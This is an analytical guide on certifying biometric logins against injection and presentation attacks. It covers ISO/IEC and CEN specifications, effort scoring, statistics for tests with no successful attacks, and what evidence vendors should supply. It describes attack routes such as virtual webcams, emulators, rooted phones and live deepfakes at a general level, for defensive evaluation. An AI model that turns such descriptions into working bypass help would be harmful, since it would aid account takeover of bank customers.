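ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of the international standard, lists injection methods besides virtual webcams, including an external video capture card and an emulator that runs a phone app on a computer. An attacker can also intercept the app's request for a camera picture and return a different one.

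The difficulty of injecting video depends on the device. Virtual webcams are widely available for computers. On a phone, the attacker usually has to remove the operating system's restrictions (rooting) and work out how the app handles the camera. A test of a phone app is therefore weak evidence about the same vendor's web login. Certificates can be limited to one platform. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* carries a notice that the vendor Identomat passed a high-level injection test for its iOS software, which wouldn't cover a browser.

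The false sample can be an unaltered recording of the victim, an altered recording such as a deepfake, or an entirely synthetic face or voice. Attackers can prepare a deepfake in advance or generate it live during the login. ISO/IEC's examples include replays, edited photos, deepfakes and blends of two faces, but not adversarial perturbations. The omission matters because perturbations are easier to inject than to present to a camera or microphone. The laboratory chooses the samples and can tailor them to the product, so a buyer worried about perturbations can ask for them.

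### What can stop each part

The most direct defence against the method is a sensor that signs each recording with a secret key. The server checks the signature, and a file from a virtual webcam won't have a valid one. Many consumer cameras lack this protection. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that experts at the European Association for Biometrics consider such proof from the camera's firmware technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon. A signature shows only that the recording came from the sensor, so presentation attack detection (PAD) is still needed to catch a deepfake played on a tablet in front of the camera.

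Phones offer a weaker substitute called attestation, in which the hardware or operating system sends the server a signed statement about the phone's state, for instance that the app is unmodified and the phone isn't rooted. This doesn't establish where a particular picture came from. The app can also look for emulators and virtual cameras itself, but a skilled attacker can try to disable those checks because they run on a device the attacker controls.

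Encrypting the connection between the app and the server stops people from altering data on the network. It doesn't help if an attacker swaps the picture before the app encrypts it, because the app will encrypt and send the fake. The ISO/IEC draft therefore calls for cryptographic protection along the whole path from the capture device to the biometric system. But it doesn't cover testing how well a vendor has built its cryptography, including the chips that store secret keys, so a vendor whose protection depends on such a chip needs a separate evaluation of it.

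The defences against the false sample start with random challenges. The system might ask the customer to turn her head right, look up and then turn left, and check that she does so. It can also challenge the device, for example by changing the camera's focus at a certain moment, and check that the picture changes to match. ISO/IEC requires the server to choose the order of the challenges and encrypt them before sending, because an attacker who controls the app could otherwise read or change them.

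Random challenges work well against samples the attacker prepared in advance. With only two possible orders, one prepared video will match half the time. If the server picks four moves at random from four directions, there are 4⁴ = 256 sequences, and one prepared video has about a 4% chance of matching at least once in ten attempts. ISO/IEC suggests that more than a hundred possible orders can prevent prepared attacks.

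An attacker can respond to a challenge with a live deepfake, which puts the victim's face on the attacker's head as it moves. According to ISO/IEC, live fakes usually have many flaws. Artefact detection looks for these, such as an unnatural blur around the mouth or cuts in synthetic speech. Challenges and artefact detection work better together because the challenge forces the attacker to use a live fake, which is easier to detect. This advantage will shrink as live deepfakes improve.

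A bank's call centre has no software on the caller's phone, so it can't check for a virtual microphone or a rooted device. Asking callers to say a random phrase doesn't stop synthetic speech, so nearly all the protection has to come from the spoofing countermeasure. When testing such a system, injecting audio is easy, and the result depends on the false samples used.

### The European specification and the ISO draft

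CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024) is the European specification. CEN approved it for provisional use, initially for three years, and is due to ask its members in late 2026 whether to turn it into a full European standard.

Vendors may cite the specification with a later year because national standards bodies republish CEN documents under their own numbers. Slovenia's 2025 version is identical to the 2024 text. Sweden's version, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (February 2026), appears to be another republication, since it is a first edition with the same scope and number of pages as the 2024 text. A product tested against "the 2026 version" has therefore probably not met any new requirements.

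The European text was the starting point for the international standard, ISO/IEC 25456. Comments on the first draft closed in June 2025, and ISO/IEC's catalogue entry for *Biometric data injection attack detection* still listed it as a working draft a year later. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), an article sponsored by the testing laboratory iBeta, gives 2027 as the planned publication date. The standard's contents could still change. The European experts are discussing a minimum list of injection methods, which would make results from different laboratories easier to compare.

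The ISO/IEC draft keeps most of the European clause headings and has three levels:

| Level | False samples | Injection methods | Time | A successful attack fails the product if its effort rating is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Basic | None | None | 2 to 3 days, or the developer's own assessment | 0 to 19 |
| 2, Substantial | At least 10 species | At least 2 | 25 person-days | 0 to 39 |
| 3, High | At least 15 species | At least 3 | At least 30 person-days | Any, unless the attack is "not practical" |

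A Level 1 claim may involve no attacks, because the developer is allowed to assess its own product. At the other levels, the 25 or 30 days include describing the product, making the fakes and writing the report, so the testers have less time than that for the attacks.

iBeta's description of its own tests gives an idea of how the upper levels differ. At Level 2, its testers use attacks such as virtual webcams and emulators. At Level 3, they modify the Android operating system so that the phone's own camera software delivers their video.

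The laboratory works from the security target, a document that describes the product, the threats it faces and its defences. The vendor may write this document, but the laboratory has to check it and try methods and samples that the document doesn't list. This makes it harder for a vendor to pass by naming only the attacks its product can stop.

In this test, an attack counts as a vulnerability once it has worked and the testers have repeated it at least once. A single vulnerability can fail the product, whereas a PAD test produces a success rate for attacks. This makes the draft stricter than the FIDO rules, which allow some fakes of every species to get through. The draft is more lenient about wrongly rejecting honest users. The laboratory has to run at least 300 legitimate logins, and the recommended maximum for wrong rejections is 15%, or 45 in 300. A product near that limit would annoy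 many customers, and part of its resistance to attack might come from rejecting a lot of people.

### Rating the effort of an attack

Whether a successful attack fails the product depends on how much effort the attack is rated as requiring. As in the Common Criteria, evaluators following the ISO/IEC draft give separate scores for working out the attack (discovery) and repeating it (exploitation). The draft adds human supervision to the six factors that BEAT proposed.

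Suppose a phone security specialist and a deepfake specialist spend eight working days on an attack against a face login. They use design documents that the vendor shares only under a confidentiality agreement, some fairly expensive equipment, and a copy of the product with its attempt limit switched off. One expert can then repeat the attack on a new victim in two days, after tuning it to the bank's settings. With the weights in the draft, this invented attack gets the following score:

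| Factor | Discovery | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 8 days | 6 | 2 days | 4 |
| Expertise | Experts in two fields | 7 | One expert | 4 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted documents | 2 | Nothing further | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 2 | Specialised | 4 |
| Access to the product | Attempt limit switched off | 2 | Needs tuning | 2 |
| Access to the victim's face | Photos from the web | 0 | Photos from the web | 0 |
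| Supervision | None | 0 | None | 0 |
| Total | | 19 | | 14 |

The rating is 19 + 14 = 33. The draft calls ratings of 10 to 19 basic, 20 to 29 enhanced basic, 30 to 39 moderate or substantial, and 40 or more high. This attack would cause a product to fail at Level 2 or 3, but not at Level 1.

The product would pass at Level 2 if the attack needed recordings that someone could make only by meeting the victim. That requirement would add four points in each phase and raise the attack's rating to 41. But the attack would be no harder for a colleague or relative of the victim, who could easily make those recordings.

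An attack's rating can also fall over time. If somebody turned the same attack into a program that an amateur could run in under an hour on ordinary equipment, the exploitation points for time, expertise and equipment would all drop to zero. The total would fall from 41 to 29, even if the discovery score stayed the same. The product would then fail the Level 2 test because of an attack that previously didn't count against it. David Yambay, iBeta's assistant director, considers this an advantage of the method, because laboratories can lower an attack's rating as technology makes it easier. But this helps a buyer only if somebody rates the attack again.

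### Two rules that decide what a pass means

Attacks rated above the level being tested don't count against the product. ISO/IEC gives the example of a product that passes at the Substantial level even though an attack rated High fooled it during the test. The evaluators treat that attack as a "residual risk".

There is a good argument for this rule. No product can resist every attacker, and many buyers don't need one that can stop a team of specialists with custom equipment. The rule also excuses fewer cheap attacks than it might seem to. An attack on an unsupervised login that uses ordinary equipment, public information and photos from the web gets no points for four of the seven factors. The most it can score on the other three is

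time (10 + 10) + expertise (7 + 6) + access to the product (4 + 4) = 41.

The next lower score on any one of these would put the attack below 40. An attack of this kind therefore counts at Level 2 unless it needs several kinds of expert, very restricted access to the product, more than 25 days to develop, and more than 25 days to repeat.

The main problem is that a buyer may not learn about the attacks the rule excuses, because the developer can keep the evaluation report private. A certificate that shows only "pass" would be the same for a product that stopped every attack and one that failed to stop an attack rated High. A bank that buys a product with a Level 2 pass should ask for the list of residual risks. The draft sets no upper limit at Level 3, but Yambay says he believes iBeta's Level 3 tests against the European specification cover ratings only up to 49. A buyer should check what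 upper limit, if any, the laboratory used.

Under the second rule, testers who can't get any injection method to work in the available time don't have to try the false samples. A product with no deepfake detection could therefore pass.

Yambay defends the general idea behind this. He considers it a good result if any part of the system stops the injection, even a part that wasn't designed to. This makes sense for a test of whether an attacker can get in today, since a deepfake that never reaches the software can't fool it. It also lets the testers spend all their time on the defence that is stopping them.

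But the block on injection may be the only layer tested, and it can fail suddenly. If a new tool for rooting phones lets attackers past the vendor's checks, the bank will depend on the product's ability to recognise a fake, which the test did not measure. A laboratory can test that ability by switching off the protection against injection before delivering the samples. The draft's rating system already allows for tests with critical countermeasures switched off, and gives such attacks extra points. A newer ISO/IEC project, *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, is meant to standardise how laboratories test and report deepfake detection.

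Both rules are older than the international draft. They appear in the July 2024 text attached to ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024), the proposal that started the project. CEN published its specification four months later, with a clause on injection methods and an annex on the pass decision that have the same headings as that text. CEN's specification therefore probably contains both rules, but matching headings don't prove that the wording is the same. A buyer can check clause 8.3 and Annex A in the version that SIS sells for 1,250 Swedish kronor.

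### iProov's 40 days without a successful injection

The second rule matters for one of the best-known results so far. iProov (2026), which sells face verification, reports that an independent laboratory, Ingenium, tested its Dynamic Liveness product for 40 days. Ingenium used its own Level 4, which builds on the European specification and, according to iProov, exceeds the specification's highest level. The evaluation covered at least three injection methods and 15 kinds of false sample. None of the methods worked, so the testers never delivered the samples.

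This is useful evidence that the tested version was hard to attack by injection, and it is much more evidence than most marketing claims about deepfakes have to support them. An outside laboratory did the evaluation, which took more than the 30 person-days that the ISO/IEC draft sets as a minimum for its highest level.

The result doesn't show that the product can recognise a deepfake, because none of the fifteen attack instruments in the test reached it. Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test* reports that the product uses signals called Flashmark to confirm that the user is present in real time. If those signals are meant to expose a false sample that has already entered the stream, the test probably didn't measure how well they work.

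iProov argues that keeping fakes out is better than trying to detect them once they are in. Blocking does have an advantage, because attackers whose samples never arrive can't learn which ones come closest to passing. But iProov also writes that defending against only the delivery or only the content leaves organisations exposed. By that standard, the test provides evidence for one of the two defences. A follow-up in which Ingenium switched off the blocking and delivered the 15 kinds of sample would provide evidence for the other.

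The product wrongly rejected 1.3% of genuine presentations, far below the 15% limit. If Ingenium ran 300 of them, the minimum in the ISO/IEC draft, the product rejected four. The 1.3% is a bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), which covers only attack detection, so a bank would still need the rejection rate for the whole login.

In its account, iProov doesn't name the software version or say whether the tests covered iPhones, Android phones, browsers or all three. Biometric Update describes the result as "Level 2 (High)" under the European specification, but in the ISO/IEC draft Level 2 is Substantial and Level 3 is High. iProov says its evidence is published, but it asks readers to contact the company for Ingenium's report. That report should settle most of these questions and show what the testers tried and how far each method got.

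### What FIDO, NIST, Kantara and ETSI require

A FIDO certificate for face verification can't replace an injection test. Version 4.1 of the FIDO Alliance requirements defines injection attack detection (IAD), but covers only matching and presentation attack detection (PAD). The documentation check for injected faces can show that a vendor has considered the problem, but not that a defense it describes, such as a virtual camera detector, works.

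The US government has different rules for logins and enrolment. For logins, Temoshok and colleagues require the system to authenticate the sensor, or a device whose sensor resists replacement, before it captures a sample. This guards against the injection method but doesn't detect a false sample. It is also a design rule, so a vendor's claim to comply doesn't show that anyone has tried to get around it. For enrolment, a companion volume, SP 800-63A-4, requires IAD, in section 3.14 according to Biometric Update. A vendor that says it "meets NIST 800-63-4" should therefore specify which volume it means.

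The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services against these guidelines, turns NIST's requirements into criteria that an assessor can check. Biometric Update reports that Kantara published its criteria for enrolment in March 2026 and later added those for logins. Assessments take place every three years, and services certified under the previous revision of the guidelines can wait until their next one to be checked against the new criteria, so a service could hold a valid Kantara certificate until 2029 without an assessor having checked it for IAD. Even under the new criteria, a buyer should ask whether the assessor relied on attacks run by a laboratory or on the vendor's description of its defences.

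Europe has gone further for identity proofing, which means checking who someone is before giving them an account or a digital certificate. According to Biometric Update, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute's specification ETSI TS 119 461 already requires injection testing with documented evidence. It covers both unattended checks and video calls with a human operator. Yambay says that Europe is also moving towards a deadline for vendors to be tested against CEN/TS 18099, and that this is pushing many of them to arrange tests. A bank may still have to ask for a separate test of its everyday login, because a vendor can meet an identity-proofing rule by testing only the software that enrols new customers.

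## How much does a test with no successful attacks prove?

The best result a vendor can report is that no attack succeeded, as iProov did after 40 days of injection testing. How much this proves depends on how the testers worked. If they repeated one attack many times, simple statistics can estimate how high its success rate might still be. If they were searching for a way in, the strength of the evidence depends on how well they searched, which the number of attempts doesn't measure.

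### The rule of three

Suppose a laboratory presents paper masks to a face login 150 times, and the login rejects them every time. The attack's observed success rate is 0%, but the true rate may be higher. A mask that works on average once in 200 tries would fail 150 times in a row almost half the time.

Let p be the true chance that one attempt succeeds, and n the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how high p could plausibly be, statisticians usually look for the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

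(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If none of 150 attack attempts succeeds, the upper 95% confidence bound on the true success rate is 1.98%. If the true rate were any higher, more than 95% of 150-attempt tests would include at least one success.

A shortcut comes from taking logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

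This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications so far, but only for more than 30 cases. For 15 cases, the rule gives an upper limit of 20%, while the exact formula gives 18.1%.

### 150 attempts or 15 people?

In the FIDO Alliance procedure, the 150 attempts with each species of fake use fakes of 15 people, ten attempts per person. Ten attempts with the same mask are unlikely to be independent. If the mask is a poor likeness, it may fail every time, and the later failures then add almost no evidence beyond the first.

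*Measuring Verification Device Error Rates* compares this kind of test to drawing coins from a crate of biased coins and flipping each one several times. Each coin stands for a person, and its bias is that person's error rate. Flipping the same coin more times reveals more about that coin, but learning about the crate requires drawing more coins. *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, a guide to measuring error rates, likewise says that ten samples from each of 100 people give less certainty than one sample from each of 1,000 people.

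The upper bound after a clean test therefore depends on what counts as a trial:

| Independent trials | n | Upper 80% bound | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt | 150 | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| Only the people | 15 | 10.2% | 18.1% |

The second row assumes that all ten attempts on a person have the same outcome, so its bound applies to the share of people whose masks work. If masks worked every time for one customer in ten and never for the rest, a test with 15 people would include none of the vulnerable customers about one time in five (0.9¹⁵ = 21%).

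The truth probably lies between these extremes. A common rough formula for the number of independent trials is

effective n = total attempts / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of attempts per person and ρ is the correlation between attempts on the same person. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the 150 attempts are worth about 41 independent ones, and the upper 95% bound is about 7%. But a clean test gives no way of estimating ρ, because every result is the same. Unless the vendor has other evidence that the attempts were independent, a cautious buyer should use the number of people.

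Even 15 may be too high a count. If one tester made all the masks and presented them to one phone in one room, a mistake by that tester could have spoiled all 15.

### FIDO's 80% bounds

The FIDO Alliance uses 80% upper confidence bounds for false accepts and false rejects, instead of the usual 95%. A product whose true error rate is exactly at the limit then has about a 1 in 5 chance of passing, compared with 1 in 20 at 95%. In a simulation with 245 people and 298,900 comparisons between strangers, a product could have up to 23 false accepts and still meet the limit of 1 in 10,000 at 80% confidence, but only 17 at 95%.

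The laboratory calculates these bounds by bootstrapping. It draws people at random from the test group, allowing repeats, until it has a new group of the same size. It then redraws each person's attempts in the same way and calculates the error rate. It repeats this process at least 1,000 times, and the upper bound is the error rate that 80% of the rounds stay below. This method accounts for errors that cluster by person. If one person caused most of the errors, some rounds include that person several times and others not at all, so the error rate varies more between rounds and the bound rises.

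Bootstrapping doesn't work when a test has no errors, because every resample also has an error rate of zero. In that case, FIDO uses a version of the rule of three, in which the 80% upper bound on the error rate is 1.61/n, since ln 0.2 is about −1.61. For false rejects in the smallest tests, FIDO sets n at 25, the number of people, even though each person makes ten attempts. The bound is then 6.4%, just under the 7% limit.

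FIDO's procedure sets no upper confidence bound for presentation attacks. It compares only the observed success rate with the limit, so an attack species passes the stricter 7% limit with ten successes in 150 attempts. Even if all the attempts were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate of about 11%, at 95% confidence. If FIDO treated attacks the way it treats false rejects, a test on 15 people with no successful attacks would still fail the 7% limit, because the upper bound at 80% confidence would be 1.61/15, or 10.7%. To show a rate below 7% with no successes, a laboratory would need 23 people at 80% confidence or 42 at 95%.

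### How pooling hides a weak spot

A vendor can get a much lower figure by adding up attacks of different species. In this invented test, the product has a serious weakness against paper masks:

| Species | Attacks | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo | 500 | 0 | 0% |
| Photo on a phone | 500 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Video on a tablet | 350 | 2 | 0.6% |
| Paper mask | 150 | 45 | 30% |
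| All species | 1,500 | 48 | 3.2% |

A confidence bound on the pooled rate can still hide a weakness to one type of attack. The upper 95% bound is about 4%, but an attacker with a paper mask gets in 30% of the time. If the vendor tested another 5,000 printed photos and none were accepted, the pooled rate would fall to 0.7% without any change to the product.

Pooling results across species can mislead even when every attack fails. If 14 species each fail 150 times, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/2,100, or 0.14%, on the average success rate across the species. The bound for the worst species is still 2%, because a species with a 2% success rate would have about a 5% chance of failing all 150 times, however many other fakes the laboratory tried. If only the people count as independent, that bound is again 18%.

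### Repeated attempts

As in the earlier examples, an attacker's chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a 7% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 30% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 52% chance in ten. FIDO lets a remote face verification product allow at most five attempts.

A clean test of 15 people, with ten attempts on each, can't rule out an 18% chance that an attacker with ten tries gets into a given account. The same formula gives this result whether or not the attempts on each person are independent. If every attempt is independent, the upper 95% bound is 1.98% per attempt, which becomes 1 − 0.9802¹⁰ = 18.1% over ten attempts. If all the attempts on a person have the same outcome, the bound is also 18.1%, however many times the attacker tries. The two figures agree because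 both are based on 15 people who each withstood ten attempts. The 18.1% bound only requires the 15 people to be independent of one another.

Other calculations depend more on attempts being independent, and their results can be too high or too low if they aren't. If a mask always works for 7% of customers and never for the rest, the chance of getting into a random account is 7% whether the attacker makes one attempt or ten. The chance can also stay below the formula's result if the product asks for more evidence after each failure.

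An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula suggests. Suppose the first attempt has a 7% chance, and each failure helps the attacker improve the lighting or the angle of the mask, which adds three percentage points to the next attempt. The chance of success over five attempts is then

1 − 0.93 × 0.90 × 0.87 × 0.84 × 0.81 = 50%,

compared with 30% for independent attempts. Some products also update the stored reference after each successful login. A fake that gets in once might then make the reference more like the fake, and the next attempt easier. FIDO's laboratories switch this updating off before testing, so their results wouldn't show the effect.

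### Attackers don't choose at random

All these calculations estimate how often an attack would succeed if the attacker chose fakes and victims the way the laboratory did. Real attackers can choose the fake that works best and the customer who is easiest to impersonate.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 customers, and a certain kind of mask works every time for 20 of them and never for the others. A laboratory that tests a large random sample will correctly report a success rate of about 2%. But an attacker who has photos of the customers and a copy of the software can find out at home which 20 are vulnerable, then target one of them with a success rate close to 100%. Testing more random customers would make the 2% figure more precise, but no closer to this attacker's success rate.

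Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield point out in *Fundamental issues in biometric performance testing* that what a test measures is usually only a proxy for what people want to know. They define uncertainty as doubt about how well a result represents the quantity it is supposed to measure, which can remain even if nobody made a mistake. Statistical methods can assess some of that uncertainty from repeated measurements, but the rest needs other evidence, such as expert judgment. In an attack test, the confidence bound accounts for chance variation in the results, but not for whether the masks were as good as a criminal's.

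The gap between laboratory and field performance can be large even without an attacker. In slides for the same talk, Wayman and colleagues cite the US Biometric Consortium, which asked in 1994 why biometric systems perform differently in the field than in the laboratory, "often by orders of magnitude".

### Measuring a rate or looking for a way in

In Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*, Andrew Hughes, who works for the face verification company FaceTec and sits on the ISO committee for injection attacks, describes two approaches to testing. Biometrics specialists analyse large tests statistically to find out how likely an attack is to work, while information security specialists ask, "did I get in or not?"

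The second question, whether a vulnerability exists, needs far fewer attempts. Under the ISO/IEC draft on injection attacks, one success and one repetition are enough to establish a vulnerability, even after hundreds of failures. Those failures still matter to a bank, because its limit on attempts would usually stop an attack that works once in 500 tries.

When the search finds nothing, the important question is how likely these testers were to find a weakness if there was one.

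One way to weigh a failed search is to start with what the buyer already believes. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends this for events that haven't happened yet, and warns that using upper 95% bounds to be cautious can backfire in later decisions. Suppose a bank thinks there is an even chance that a product has a weakness a skilled attacker could exploit. If the testers would find such a weakness 30% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance that it exists to

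(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) = 41%.

If they would find it 90% of the time, the chance falls to 9%. Both teams would report no successful attacks, but the second team's report is much stronger evidence.

Nobody knows exactly how likely testers are to find a weakness that exists. A laboratory could estimate its own detection rate by planting known weaknesses in copies of a product, without telling its testers, and counting how many they find. The estimate would probably overstate their ability to find new kinds of weakness, but it would expose a team that misses familiar ones. Without such a check, the buyer has to judge how thorough the search was from the testers' skill, time and access, and from what they tried.

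### Why rates are still useful

A bank may have to choose between two products even when a search for attacks can show that both are vulnerable. If the same laboratory tries the same fakes on both, and one accepts 30 of 150 while the other accepts three, the second is probably better against those fakes. The bank should check that the 30 successes didn't come from only three people's masks. A smaller difference, such as three successes versus eight, could easily be due to chance.

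Upper bounds are a poor basis for comparing products. If one product stops all of 50 attacks and another stops all of 1,500, the rule of three gives 95% upper bounds of 6% and 0.2% on their rates of successful attack. That difference comes entirely from the size of the tests, so the first product isn't necessarily 30 times worse. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that such bounds can mislead people who compare risks, and that combining several of them gives a more pessimistic result than the 95% confidence level suggests.

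Ivrissimtzis, Houliston and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, propose a way to compare classifiers that treats the two types of error differently. For a login, testers could set each product's threshold just strict enough to stop every fake in a shared test set, then measure the share of honest users it rejects. A product that rejects 3% at that setting would rank above one that rejects 12%.

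Rates can also show progress over time. Schuckers concludes from a series of public competitions that algorithms for presentation attack detection (PAD) are improving, but that PAD is "still not a solved problem". A yes-or-no result would show only that the problem remains unsolved. A vendor can also use rates to track its own product.

Error rates are the right measure for honest users, because they don't look for ways to be rejected. A bank can test a representative sample and use ordinary statistics. Under the "rule of 30" in *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, testers need to see at least 30 errors in independent trials to be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed one. If a product rejects four of 300 honest logins, the observed rate is 1.3%, but the upper 95% confidence bound is about 3%. Meeting the rule of 30 at that observed rate would take about 2,300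 logins, ideally each from a different person.

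## What should a vendor hand over, and how long does it stay valid?

A bank can learn little from a clean test result unless it knows who ran the test, what they tested, how, and for how long. A vendor that wants customers to rely on its claim should give them a file of evidence and renew parts of it as the product and the attacks change.

### The evidence file

| Item | Minimum acceptable form | What should disqualify it |
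|---|---|---|
| Scoped claim | Attack class, attacker's access and budget, successes out of attempts, and honest users rejected at the same thresholds | "Unbeatable", a percentage without a number of attempts, or a claim wider than the tests |
| Threat model | What the attacker wants, knows, can do and can spend, and which attacks the vendor leaves to others | An attacker who doesn't know about the defence, or who may make only invisible changes |
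| Target of evaluation | Versions of the app, server software and networks; devices; thresholds; attempt limit | A version or setting that differs from the product on sale |
| PAD report by species | People, attempts and successes for each species, for PAD alone and for the full system | Only a pooled rate, or only a pass letter |
| Injection report | Platforms, methods tried and how far each got, plus results for false samples with the injection block switched off | A check of documents only, or a claim to detect deepfakes that never reached the detector |
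| Adaptive perturbation report | Attacks on the matcher and PAD together by testers who had the model, with days, queries and failed ideas | A fixed set of attacks, or a robustness figure from an image classifier |
| Honest-user errors by group | Rejection rate for the whole login, with the number of people in each group | An overall average, or thresholds that differ from the attack tests |
| Residual vulnerabilities | Every attack that worked, its effort rating, and a fix or a reason for accepting it | A refusal to show the attacks that the laboratory excused |
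| Field monitoring | Confirmed break-ins, how staff look for them, and a deadline for telling customers | "No fraud reported", with no account of how anyone looked |

A disqualified item counts as missing. It leaves that part of the vendor's claim unsupported, but it doesn't prove that the product is weak.

No standard or regulator appears to ask for this whole file. The closest legal model is a case from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising. It accused IntelliVision, whose face recognition software runs in home security systems, of lacking adequate evidence that a photo or video couldn't trick its anti-spoofing technology. IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegation.

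Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, IntelliVision may advertise how well its software detects spoofing only if it has "competent and reliable testing" that supports the claim when the company makes it. The company must record the dates and results of all its tests, the method, the number of people and images, and any changes testers made to the images. It must also keep information that contradicts the results. Each violation could cost it up to $51,744.

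The rule about contradicting results belongs in any purchase contract, because the order binds only IntelliVision and doesn't make the company give its records to customers. Without the rule, a vendor could commission five tests, fail four and show customers only the fifth. The order also requires only that experts generally accept the test methods as reliable. Experts accept PAD tests for measuring resistance to photos and masks, so a buyer still has to check that the test fits the claim.

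Error rates by group are reliable only if each group has enough people. If a laboratory splits 300 honest logins evenly between six groups, each group has 50. Even if the system rejects none of a group's 50 logins, its true rejection rate for that group could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence and assuming the logins are independent.

Field data are the easiest item to misread. In a typical example, FaceTec's *Liveness Detection Security Report* (2023) states that the company performed over a billion checks a year and had received no fraud reports from any customer with a "properly deployed, up-to-date version". That condition leaves out customers who were slow to update. A fake that the system accepts also looks like any other login in a bank's records, so no one can report it until someone notices a loss and traces it to the face check.

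A bank could instead have staff re-examine a random sample of accepted logins. If they checked 3,000 and found no fakes, the true share could still be as high as 0.1% by the rule of three, or a million fakes per billion accepted logins. This bound also assumes that the staff can recognise a good fake.

### How much evidence to ask for

The same attack success rate can pose much more risk in one use than in another. Suppose an attack works on 2% of accounts. A thief would have to steal about 50 phones to unlock one. An attacker who can inject deepfakes into a bank's recovery page might try 50,000 accounts and take over 1,000.

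According to Biometric Update, experts at the European Association for Biometrics also say that presentation attacks are mostly manual and small in scale, while someone who has found a way to inject data can repeat the attack at volume. Temoshok and colleagues recommend comparing biometrics on the user's own device where possible, because attacks on a central server can reach more people.

For **phone unlock**, the vendor should mainly provide the PAD report, the exact version tested and the error rates for honest users. A buyer can reasonably accept a lighter injection test because the phone's maker controls the camera and the path its data takes, and the attacker needs the phone in hand. A short adaptive test is still worthwhile because a thief can practise on an identical phone.

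A bank login needs every item in the table. How good the results have to be depends on the second factor. If the customer's phone also holds a secret key, a bank might accept a moderate attack success rate for small payments, but it shouldn't accept the same rate for a login that relies on the face alone.

**Account recovery** should have the strictest requirements because the customer has often lost the phone or forgotten the password, so the face may be the only check left. An attacker can also avoid a well-protected login if recovery is easier to break. The file should include tests of white-box attacks and live deepfakes delivered with the injection block switched off. The bank should allow few attempts, make the new owner wait before moving money, and warn the customer through the old contact details.

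If the vendor can't produce that evidence, the bank can use face authentication for logins and another method for account recovery. Temoshok and colleagues require US government services to offer a non-biometric option in any case. That option needs the same scrutiny, because an attacker can choose it too.

### Who tests, who pays and who reads the report

Vendors usually pay for the tests that customers rely on. This gives a laboratory some reason to be lenient, since a vendor can take its next product elsewhere. Accreditation helps because an outside body checks the laboratory's methods and competence, but it covers only particular kinds of test. FaceTec (2025), in a summary of its outside testing, notes that recognition of a laboratory's reports depends on the test falling within the laboratory's accredited scope. A laboratory with years of accredited work on masks may have little experience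 with injection attacks and even less with adversarial perturbations, so a buyer should check which tests the accreditation covers.

It matters less that the vendor pays for the test if it doesn't control the testing or the report. The buyer, or a group of buyers, can choose the laboratory, agree on the threat model with it and receive the report directly. The vendor can still pay and correct factual errors, but shouldn't be able to stop the report or remove a finding.

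A small bank has little power to insist on any of this. It could share the cost of testing with other customers of the same product, or ask for whatever reports already exist and treat anything they don't cover as a weakness. It can also limit the damage from a successful attack by requiring more than a face match to move money.

A pass letter can't replace the full report, and even a detailed summary can leave gaps. In its published summary, FaceTec lists the laboratory, month and software version for most of its tests, and the number of attacks for several, which is far more than most advertisements contain. But it omits the error rate for honest users in its latest injection and mask test, stating only that the product met the requirement. The summary doesn't mention any test with adversarial perturbations, and it gives the length of one penetration test as 200 hours in one place and more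 than 160 in another.

The summary also reports that the product rejected all 48 injection attacks in a laboratory test on Android, iOS and the web. These attacks were a mixture of emulators, virtual cameras and software tampering, so the total can't be used to calculate a meaningful limit on the success rate of any one attack. If all 48 had been independent tries of the same attack, the upper 95% bound on its success rate would be about 6%. The buyer needs to know what the testers tried on each platform and how they adapted when an attack failed.

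### Does disclosure help attackers?

Vendors have a fair reason to keep reports private. A good report on a successful attack explains how to carry it out, and working that out is often the hardest part.

That argument justifies keeping the recipe secret, but not most of the file. An attacker gains little from learning that testers tried 200 paper masks on version 6.3 and that nine worked. A vendor can publish the scoped claim, the version, the kinds of attack, the attempts and successes, the testers' budget and the honest-user errors. The bank's security staff can read the rest under a confidentiality agreement, on the vendor's premises if necessary. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a sound design should stay secure even when they know how it works.

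The confidentiality agreement should still let the bank show the report to its regulator and auditors, and tell customers about a weakness that has already cost them money. It should also set a date by which the vendor has to fix or disclose each vulnerability, so that the vendor can't protect its reputation by keeping an unfixed flaw secret indefinitely.

This may become less disputed in Europe. The experts quoted by Biometric Update expect that vendors will have to disclose their security methods as standards bodies tighten their testing rules.

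### What a bug bounty adds

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who find a way past its defences. Unlike a laboratory test, which ends after a few weeks, a bounty can run for years on the current version and attract people with ideas that no laboratory had.

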